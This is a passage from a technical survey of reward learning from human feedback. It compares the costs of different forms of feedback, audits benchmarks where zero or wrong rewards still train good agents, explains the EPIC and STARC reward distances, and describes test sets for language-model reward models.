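| Two clips of 64 steps, with a reason | 33 minutes |
| Two twelve-minute videos of house building | 40 hours |

The longer queries may be worth the time. In the car-racing method, the reason a person gives for a preference changes how much weight the learner gives it. With Kazantzidis and colleagues' example weights, the target probability for the preferred clip is 1 if the other clip was unsafe and 0.75 if the person just liked it less. The user also spends a few minutes driving in a learned simulator to produce the clips, and a count of queries doesn't include that time.

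The number of queries also doesn't show how long a person spends waiting between them. OPRIDE retrains its reward and value functions after each answer, so the person has to come back for every one of its ten questions, while someone labelling a fixed set of 50 pairs can finish in one sitting. A benchmark that counts only answered queries also leaves out the time spent on skipped ones, where the person has to watch both clips before deciding that neither is worth judging.

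Feedback from other tasks is also easy to overlook. PrefO2O needs no human answers on a new task, but in its usual Meta-World setting it first uses 100 answers on each of three earlier tasks. That amounts to 300 answers for a single new task, or 30 per task if there are ten. One rival method received the same 300 answers plus 100 on the new task and still performed poorly, though Wang and colleagues note that its designers had intended it for about ten thousand answers across ten tasks.

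Matching the amount of robot experience doesn't solve the problem either. In one test, Yang and colleagues gave rival methods the true reward for 10,000 steps, and gave FB-PbRL 2,000 comparisons between 400 segments covering the same number of steps. Although the experience was equal, no person could easily supply the 10,000 exact rewards that the rival methods received. Each segment also appeared in ten pairs on average, so a person would probably judge the later pairs faster than the early ones.

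BASALT's ten-hour limit is fairer in this respect, because a team could divide the time between comparisons, labels and corrections as it liked. Setting a similar limit in a benchmark with a simulated teacher would require measuring how long people take to answer each kind of query, because the simulated teacher answers instantly.

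## Which form of feedback works best in control tasks?

Most benchmarks use one form of feedback, usually comparisons, and test different algorithms on it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) varied the form of feedback and kept the training procedure largely the same. It tested six forms in ten environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid), the Meta-World robot-arm task Sweep Into, and three driving tasks.

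### Six ways to label the same behaviour

The researchers trained expert policies on the hidden reward and saved copies during training. These copies, which ranged from clumsy to skilled, produced 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps in each environment. A program then made about 10,000 labels for each form of feedback.

| Form | How the program made a label |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of returns into ten equal bands and gave each segment a score from 1 to 10 |
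| Comparison | Preferred the segment with the higher return, leaving out pairs that were nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Had several experts start from the same state as a segment, and kept the best attempt if it beat the original |
| Correction | Paired that expert attempt with the segment it improved on |
| Description | Sorted similar states and actions into 10,000 groups and gave each group its average reward |
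| Descriptive preference | Preferred whichever of two groups had the higher average reward |

In HalfCheetah, for example, a description might amount to "when the body leans forward and the back leg pushes like this, the reward is about 2". The researchers trained a separate reward model on each form of feedback, then trained an agent on each model without further feedback. The main results are averages over five datasets, each with its own random seed.

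Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the highest returns, but demonstrations did best in Swimmer. Other forms of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many of the environments. In three environments, some agents trained on feedback did as well as the experts, but in Swimmer and Ant they fell well short of agents trained on the hidden reward.

### Noise, small budgets and mixtures

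To imitate human error, Metz and colleagues added random noise to the rewards before making the labels, so close comparisons flipped more often than clear ones. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy. Descriptions were the most robust, and noise seriously affected the resulting agents only in Swimmer. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly those trained on corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying too heavily on pairs that were almost equal. For demonstrations, the researchers distorted the recorded states and actions instead, so the same noise level may not represent the same amount of human error.

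With fewer labels, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. This test was somewhat unfair to descriptions because the researchers sampled from the 10,000 small groups they had already made, which left many situations without a label. With a budget of 100 descriptions, a sensible designer would instead make 100 large groups that covered every situation roughly.

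Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six reward models, after putting them on the same scale. The resulting agent matched the best single form of feedback in HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average form in Walker2d. In early trials on HalfCheetah, every pair of forms without corrections did better than either form alone. Corrections were the weakest form in those trials, and adding them made the mixtures worse. Combining a few good forms therefore looks more promising than averaging all of them.

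### An accurate reward model can train a worse agent

The reward models' accuracy did not reliably predict how well the agents performed. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the hidden reward, but the agents performed poorly. In Humanoid, the correlations were lower, especially for demonstrations, yet some agents performed nearly as well as the experts.

Suppose, for example, that ten behaviours have true rewards from 1 to 10. One reward model scores them all correctly except that it swaps the top two. Its correlation with the true rewards is 0.99, but an agent that maximises it picks the behaviour worth 9. Another model gives the best behaviour a 1 and everything else a 0. Its correlation is only 0.52, but the agent picks the behaviour worth 10. A model trained to score expert demonstrations above random behaviour may resemble the second one, but such a model gives an agent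 little guidance until the agent gets close to what the expert did.

### What the labels would cost a person

Descriptions probably did well largely because the feedback was simulated. Each description gives the learner a number taken almost directly from the hidden reward, and it applies to a single step, so the learner doesn't have to work out which part of a segment mattered. A comparison gives at most one bit of information about the total reward over up to 100 steps. To write the same descriptions, a person would have to score an average of many joint angles, speeds and forces. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

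Demonstrations and corrections had a different problem because they depended on suboptimal experts. In Walker2d, the four experts' average returns ranged from about 3,700 to 5,900. The program kept an expert's attempt only if it beat the original segment, so a correction without added noise still ranked its pair correctly. But the attempt could fall short of the best possible behaviour, and then neither form of feedback showed the learner that behaviour.

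People also care about things that the hidden reward leaves out. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which the screen displayed both returns, yet most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring segment because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The study had only five volunteers, but it shows why a form of feedback that copies the hidden reward perfectly may look better in a benchmark than it would in use.

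Comparing forms of feedback at equal numbers of labels, like comparing them at equal query budgets, doesn't account for differences in effort. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours, while 10,000 demonstrations of 30 seconds would take 83 hours. The study therefore shows what a learner can extract from each form when labeling time is ignored, but not how best to use an hour of someone's time.

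### A demonstration first, then comparisons

Studies that combine demonstrations with comparisons come closer to answering that question. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time. Comparisons also depend on the agent producing behaviour worth judging. If it never finds the key in a maze, there is no clip of it doing so for people to choose.

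"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" tests a method in which an agent first learns to imitate recordings of an expert playing, then trains with a reward model that learns from comparisons between clips of the agent's play. The tests covered nine Atari games and used up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them simulated. The researchers ran each setting three times, except those with human teachers.

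About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The benefit of demonstrations depended on how hard the game was to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress with comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with all 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually one playthrough, helped a lot, and half worked about as well as the full set.

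Poor demonstrations could harm learning. In the racing game Enduro, the expert played badly, and agents learned better without the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues also tried creating extra comparisons automatically by marking each expert clip as better than a clip of the early agent. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.

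*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* combines the two forms differently. Its method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to set the starting probabilities of the candidate rewards, then refines them with comparisons that the learner chooses. Demonstrations get a very low rationality coefficient, 0.02, so a few good comparisons can outweigh a bad demonstration. For example, if one candidate reward gives a demonstration a return 50 points higher than another does, the demonstration makes the first only e^(0.02 × 50), or about 2.7, times as likely as the second.

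The paper also proves that, when the learner chooses its questions by information gain, asking for demonstrations first is at least as informative as asking for them last. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but the learner can use an early one to choose its later questions.

In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the learner as much as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a task with the Fetch robot arm. Three demonstrations were better than one in Lunar Lander but worse in the Fetch task, where good demonstrations are harder to give.

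Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person tried DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and a method that used five demonstrations alone. They thought the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again. Many had struggled with the keyboard controls. In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations learned to avoid the block so strongly that it never tried to reach the goal when the block was nearer than before.

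People didn't rate DemPref as easier to use, though. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, which added up to 11 minutes of waiting. It also chose its questions by volume removal, which tends to produce options that are hard to tell apart.

### Telling the robot what to change

A comparison doesn't let the person say why they prefer one option. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, instead show the person one trajectory and ask for a remark such as "move farther from the stove". Two neural networks turn the trajectory and the remark into vectors, φ and ψ. The sum φ + ψ stands for an imagined trajectory with the requested change, and the learner treats the remark as a preference for it:

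$$P(\text{changed} \succ \text{shown}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\phi + \psi) - r(\phi))}}$$

The learner also uses the person's choice of topic as evidence by training the reward model to score the requested change above the changes that other remarks would have produced.

Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon in a toy kitchen without hitting a pan. They answered 20 queries with remarks and 20 with comparisons; half started with remarks and half with comparisons. Remarks scored 23.9% higher on average across the survey questions, which included whether people found each form satisfactory in three respects. Remarks also took 11.3% less time per query, including the typing, because people had only one trajectory to watch.

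| | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 people | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Every five queries, participants also rated the trajectory that the robot currently ranked best. Over the session, these ratings were significantly higher with remarks.

The study's design gave language some advantages. Participants had just finished another study in which they gave the robot remarks, so they had practised that form of feedback but not comparisons. Both methods chose their queries at random, so we don't know how well carefully chosen comparisons would have done. The time saving also excludes preparation. Hirota and colleagues first had to collect 321 robot trajectories and match them with sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. The robot may not understand remarks about anything else.

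### Ratings that only need the right order

Ratings did not stand out in the study by Metz and colleagues, but newer work suggests that this may partly reflect how the learner used them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces a method called R4, which uses only the order of the ratings. It draws one trajectory from each rating class, ranks these trajectories by their predicted returns, and compares each rank R̂ with the person's rating c:

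$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\right)^2$$

Suppose a person rates three trajectories 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) and 2 (good), and the reward model predicts returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. The predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Training uses a smooth version of the ranks, because ordinary ranks change in jumps. An earlier method, RbRL, pulls all the trajectories in a class towards the same return. R4 lets their returns differ, as long as every "good" trajectory scores above every "neutral" one.

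The researchers tested R4 on six simulated tasks against RbRL and three methods that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE and the later SURF and QPA. The table shows the average final return over five runs.

| Task | R4 (ratings) | RbRL (ratings) | Best method using comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
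| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4, which learns from ratings, beat the comparison methods on all six tasks when given as many ratings as they had comparisons. A person giving the ratings would also have had half as many clips to watch. But RbRL, which also learns from ratings, did worse than the best comparison method on four of the tasks. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between ratings and comparisons.

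The simulated ratings were also unusually detailed. Early in training, the program sorted returns into as many as 17 bands. A rating with 16 equally likely levels carries four bits of information, while a comparison carries one. When eight people rated clips for the same study, they used between 4 and 12 levels. R4 still learned much better from their ratings than RbRL did, with an average return of 1,410 against 724 on a hopping task. The raters reported a low workload, about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But nobody in the study made comparisons, so we can't tell from it whether people find ratings or comparisons easier.

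In Cheetah-run, too, the more accurate reward model trained the worse agent. PEBBLE's reward model scored 0.88 on how closely its ranking of trajectories matched the hidden reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1, while R4's scored 0.60. Yet PEBBLE's agent reached a return of only 464, lower than R4's. Each ranking score was computed on trajectories from that method's own training, so the two are not strictly comparable.

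### Matching the form to the task

Taken together, these studies favour different forms under different conditions.

| Condition | Form it favours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is unlikely to find good behaviour by itself, and someone can show it | One or a few demonstrations, then comparisons | Nine Atari games; the Fetch study with 15 people |
| Nobody can perform the task well | Comparisons or ratings | Harm from poor demonstrations in Enduro |
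| The budget is small and there is no other data | Comparisons | Tests with fewer labels by Metz and colleagues |
| People can apply a scale with several levels | Ratings, with a method that relies only on their order | R4 in simulation, with limited human evidence |
| People can say what is wrong, and data already links such remarks to behaviour | Remarks | The kitchen study with ten people |
| Someone can reliably score groups of similar situations | Descriptions | Simulation only |

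The first row has the strongest support, because simulations and a study with people on a real robot support the same conclusion. The table omits corrections because the simulated ones were so unlike what people do. A program replaced the whole segment with an expert's attempt, whereas a person might give the arm a brief push. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people correct a robot without touching it, by changing the scene around it.

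## Does a high score show that the reward was learned?

Comparisons so far have mostly measured a method by the return of the agent it trains. That return depends on the learned reward, but also on the recordings the agent learned from, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the rules for ending an episode. On some tasks, these other factors are enough to produce a good score.

### Training on a useless reward

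In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested this on 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, or with the dataset's average reward at every step. They then trained agents with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with better outcomes. The table shows average returns over three runs for seven of the datasets.

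| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86.3% |
| Flow-merge-random (traffic) | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | 2.5% |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 0% |
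| Hopper-expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 0% |

To calculate the loss, Shin and colleagues compare the return from using the true reward with the returns from three alternatives: the average reward, a reward of zero everywhere, and a policy that acts at random. The loss is the gap between the true reward and the best alternative, divided by the gap between the true reward and the worst. On six of the 17 datasets, the average reward led to a higher return than the true reward.

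Five datasets passed the test, with losses of about 20% or more: the first four in the table and a robot-kitchen task. The cut-off is a matter of judgement. An earlier version of the study, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), used 25%, which would exclude HalfCheetah-random. The kitchen task is also a doubtful choice, because its published returns round to 0.3 whether the reward is the true one or zero.

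Some of the matches are weak evidence that the reward is unnecessary. When AWR was trained with true rewards on HalfCheetah, its return was 467.8 with expert recordings and 4,096.0 with mediocre ones, so it was clearly making poor use of the expert data.

The audit matters for comparisons between methods because the small maze can show whether the choice of queries matters, while HalfCheetah-medium has almost no room for a difference. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the true reward scores 100, the average reward scores 97 on HalfCheetah-medium, compared with 102.2 for reward models trained on randomly chosen queries and 103.0 for those trained on queries chosen by disagreement. In the small maze, the average reward scores 13, random queries 78.2 and disagreement 93.5.

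Shin and colleagues also proposed tasks that the recordings never show in full. In an open maze, the recorded agent travels between random points, and the learner has to make it circle the maze or trace a "Z". In another maze, the agent has to reach a goal without crossing a forbidden area. A third set of tasks uses 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a pole attached. The learned policy kept the pole balanced and in view for 111 of 200 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. When the teacher wanted the pole to spin anticlockwise, it spun that way for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. Imitating the recordings could not have produced these results.

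### Why a useless reward can work

One explanation for a high score is that the agent is copying good data. AWR weights each recorded action by e^(A/α), where A is its estimated advantage and α is a constant. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes ordinary imitation. Suppose the recordings turn left at a junction 90 times and right 10 times. With zero rewards, the agent learns to turn left 90% of the time, which works well if an expert made the recordings. If turning right is worth 3 more and α = 1, training with the true reward gives each right turn about 20 times the weight of a left turn, and the agent turns right 69% of the time.

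A constant reward can also teach an agent to survive. Suppose a hopping robot gets 1 point per step and the episode ends when it falls. Falling after 20 steps earns 20 points and staying up for 200 steps earns 200, so the agent learns not to fall. A constant reward of −1 per step would teach it to fall as soon as possible. In both cases, the agent gets information about the task from the rule for ending the episode.

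Rewards of zero can't encourage survival in this way, but *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes another way an agent can learn to survive. Many offline algorithms are *pessimistic*, meaning they assume bad outcomes for behaviour the recordings don't cover. In one example, an agent had to reach a key without touching lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm gave the lowest value to recordings that stopped early, so it learned to go to the key. It did this with zero rewards, random rewards and even the true rewards with their signs reversed. An agent that only imitated the recordings failed.

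Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on D4RL and Meta-World. With expert recordings of Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all five algorithms produced expert-level agents even when trained on wrong rewards. With more varied recordings of Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true one, because there were many ways to stay within the data and only some were good. On the other HalfCheetah datasets, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

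They also proposed a score for how much a dataset helps an agent with the wrong reward:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}})}$$

J* is the estimated best return, and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the lowest of those three returns is 90, the score is 10. If the lowest is 20, the score is 1.25, and the reward matters much more.

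### Testing one ability at a time

In larger tasks, success or failure can have many possible causes. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of very small tasks that each isolate one cause, just as programmers test parts of a program separately.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a sure route to a reward of 1, or a shortcut with an even chance of 1 or −100 | Handling chance |
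| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Continue or end the episode, when every step is worth +1 or −1 | Bias towards long or short episodes |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid, given its position and 20 irrelevant numbers | Ignoring noise |
| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration |
| InitShift | Start from a place the expert's demonstrations never visit | Coping with a changed start |
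| Sort | Put four numbers in order by swapping them | Learning a general rule |

Other tasks test continuous movement, large numbers of inputs and unfamiliar positions. In RiskyPath, the shortcut has an average reward of −49.5, but a learner that assumes the expert can control random outcomes may infer that the expert likes the risk.

Freire and colleagues ran several algorithms on these tasks, with 15 runs each. The clearest result came from three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent to behave so that a classifier can't distinguish it from an expert. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, because they were biased towards long episodes. The third was biased towards short ones. On a walking task that ends when the robot falls, a bias towards long episodes would have given the first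 two an advantage unrelated to what they had learned from the expert.

Simple imitation was often near-optimal but close to random on Sort and on a curve-following task. The method of Christiano and colleagues had trouble with Branching, where random choices reach the reward only once in 1,024 attempts. Freire and colleagues suggest that when the agent first reaches a good state, the reward model has no data about it and may score it below a familiar, mediocre one. Training would then steer the agent away from that state, so the teacher would never see the clips needed to correct the score.

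Of the three remedies tested, making 10% of actions random when collecting clips gave the most stable improvement across tasks. Training the policy more slowly helped a little on Branching. A bonus for behaviour that was rare in past queries helped more on Branching, but hurt performance on two tasks with large state spaces, probably because the agent explored too much. A single average score on a complex task would have hidden this trade-off.

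### Comparing reward functions directly

When the true reward is known, researchers can compare it with the learned one without training an agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example of why this is useful. Suppose a user ranks three states, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the learner infers A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. A low score can also mislead, because the learned reward may be right and the reinforcement learning may have failed.

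Subtracting one reward function from another doesn't show whether they favor the same policies. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a huge difference but leaves the best policy the same. If one function gives tiny rewards, such as 0.001, and the other gives their negatives, the difference is close to zero, but the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. It replaces each reward with

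$$R_{\text{adj}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m$$

where m(s) is the average reward for moving from s to a random state with a random action, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. The researcher chooses the distributions that these states and actions come from. It then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which ignores their scale, and converts it to a distance:

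$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

For example, suppose a corridor has three squares: start, middle and goal. One reward gives 1 for every step that ends at the goal. A second reward doubles the first and adds shaping, with γ = 0.5 and potentials of 0, 2 and 4 for the start, middle and goal. The averages in the formula weight the three squares equally.

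| Move | Simple reward | Shaped reward | Simple, adjusted | Shaped, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at start | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Stay at goal | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Goal to middle | 0 | −3 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

The original columns look quite different, and the shaped reward is zero for staying at the goal. After the adjustment, one column is exactly twice the other, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Under both rewards, the best policy is to go to the goal and stay there. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this kind of measure is a *pseudometric*, because two different functions can be at distance zero.

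In a maze experiment, a reward learned from preferences had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward, while two rewards learned through a form of adversarial imitation had distances of 0.57 and 0.78. Agents trained on the preference-based reward had an average return of −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the other two rewards had average returns of −27 and −31. The same pattern appeared when the researchers moved a wall in the maze.

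The EPIC distance still depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a misleading reward that matched the true one everywhere except at a rarely visited spot, where it was far too high. On transitions from random behaviour, its distance from the true reward was only 0.02, but an agent trained on it had a return of −30. Adding expert behaviour to the sample raised the distance to 0.40. However, broader sampling can also make the distance less reliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC can evaluate a learned reward on transitions far from its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. In the corridor, for instance, EPIC's averages include a jump from start to goal that no agent can make.

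### What STARC adds

EPIC doesn't take into account how likely each outcome is. In the earlier example of an action with two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 0 and 10 rank all policies in the same way as rewards of 5 and 5, but EPIC treats the two reward functions as different. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that treat them as equal. One version replaces each reward with

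$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

where the average is over the action's real outcomes and V^π is the value of each state under a fixed policy, such as random actions. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the remaining difference.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank every policy in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below. Regret here is the true return lost by using the wrong reward to choose between two policies, as a share of the range of possible returns. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, while a large distance means that at least one choice between policies would lose a lot of return. They showed that EPIC provides neither bound on this regret.

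Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between the distance separating two rewards and regret was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. The distance estimates are less reliable in continuous tasks. With a simulated arm, STARC estimated the distance between two equivalent rewards at 0.90, when the correct value was zero. It estimated the distance to the opposite reward at 1.71, and the ranking of the rewards was still as expected, so the estimates are better for comparing learned rewards than for showing that one is correct.

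STARC's dependence on outcome probabilities is also a limitation if those probabilities change, because two rewards that it treats as equal may then favour different policies. EPIC is the more cautious choice when the agent's future environment is unknown.

### Accurate predictions and poor policies

A simpler test is whether a reward model predicts preferences it wasn't trained on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that a model can pass this test and still train a bad agent. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated preferences in each of three robot-arm tasks.

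| Task | Accuracy on new preferences | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the bad policy had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, while a policy trained on the true reward had only 3.4. The reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in finding behaviour that scored higher under the learned reward.

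In the feeding task, almost all the recorded movements approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reduce the signed distance from spoon to mouth instead of the absolute distance. Suppose the spoon can be 10 cm in front of the mouth, at the mouth, or 10 cm behind it. A model that scores these positions −10, 0 and 10 gets every comparison right when the spoon approaches from the front, but an agent trained on it moves the spoon behind the person's head. This is *causal confusion*, in which the model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data. High accuracy on new comparisons doesn't reveal the problem if those comparisons come from the same kind of data.

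Several conditions made the problem worse. In the reaching task, irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds led the arm to spin fast, because speed was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the data. When the reward model couldn't see the food on the spoon, success in the feeding task fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, although an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food either. Errors in the simulated answers also led to much worse policies, even though accuracy stayed high.

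Tien and colleagues then used EPIC to compare reward models trained on noisy and error-free answers. The noisy models were closer to the true reward on the data used for reward learning, but further from it on the behaviour the agents then produced. The distance is therefore most informative when researchers calculate it on both. Penalising the agent for leaving the training data, a common remedy in language models, made performance even worse in their test.

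These findings may help explain why Metz and colleagues saw only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the agent's return. Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

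### Wrong-reward tests in later papers

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) responded to the audits by building new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. They checked that agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards failed. Their method, LiRE, places each new segment in a ranked list by comparing it with segments already there, then derives many pairs from the list. The table shows success rates on four tasks, with 500 queries for the methods that learn from preferences.

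| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Ordinary reward model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press (from above) | 88.3% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 67.2% |
| Close box | 93.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 51.5% |
| Sweep into | 78.8% | 24.7% | 24.8% | 49.1% |
| Open drawer | 100% | 25.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% |

On two of these tasks, the ordinary reward model did no better than rewards of zero, so its 24.8% on Sweep Into doesn't show that it learned anything from the preferences. LiRE clearly did learn from them, partly because of its ranked list and partly because Choi and colleagues replaced the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear function. On the button task, the linear function alone raised the ordinary model's score to 36.9%, while the list alone raised it to 12.9%.

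Some of the newest work includes similar checks. Among the 2026 methods described earlier, OPRIDE's tests include a zero-reward baseline, and the FB-PbRL paper uses tasks chosen partly to avoid the survival instinct. The PAWS experiments include imitation, which shows how well copying the recordings would do, but not how much pessimism or early endings might add. In 2025, Metz and colleagues measured returns and also compared the learned rewards directly with the true ones. These examples are too few to show how common such checks have become.

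### What to look for in a result

A benchmark result is much easier to interpret if it includes the following:

- The scores of imitation and of agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards, using the same recordings and algorithm. A learned reward should clearly beat all of them.
- The score with the true reward, which shows how much room there was for improvement and whether the reinforcement learning worked.
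- The rule for ending episodes. If episodes end on failure or success, a test with fixed-length episodes shows how much the rule was helping.
- The true return of an agent trained on the finished reward model, alongside the model's accuracy. If the return is poor, the learned reward should also score a policy trained on the true reward, to show whether the reward or the training is at fault.
- A test in a changed environment, or an EPIC or STARC distance calculated on both the original data and the new agent's behaviour.

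## How do the methods compare when they train language models?

Measures such as EPIC and the normalised return need a ground-truth reward, and nobody can write one for the quality of a chatbot's answers. Researchers who compare ways of training language models therefore use other yardsticks:

- **Labelled pairs.** A reward model passes if it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred, or to the correct one.
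- **AI judges.** A strong language model reads two models' responses to the same prompt and picks one, which gives a win rate.
- **Human votes.** People make the same choice, often on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models.
- **Checkable answers.** A program compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs the code.

Labelled pairs are the cheapest because they test a reward model before anyone has trained a language model with it.

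### Test sets for reward models

An early test set, *RewardBench* (2024), has 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Guessing scores 50%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor as follows:

1. They collected about 3,000 prompts, mostly unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, and made sure none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models.
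2. They gathered responses from 20 models, and told some of the models to make subtle errors or drift off topic.
3. They sorted right from wrong in a different way for each domain. Two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate. Programs checked instructions such as answering without the letter "u". The researchers verified every maths item by hand.
4. They kept 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus and ties.

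In most domains, the reward model has to pick one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The "ties" domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above "brown". Scores of 5.0, 4.6 and 3.0 would pass, because the gap between "green" and "brown" (1.6) is larger than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.4).

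The final score is the average over the six domains. The highest-scoring reward model in the paper, developed by Skywork, scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than they did on the original RewardBench.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. It also has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same model. These responses contain mistakes that models made without being told to. The best reward model agreed with the voters on 66.6% of pairs, and a group of AI judges did so on 68.6%. Random guessing would again score 50%, but the highest achievable score is well below 100% because voters disagree with one another.

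### How well the scores predict a trained model

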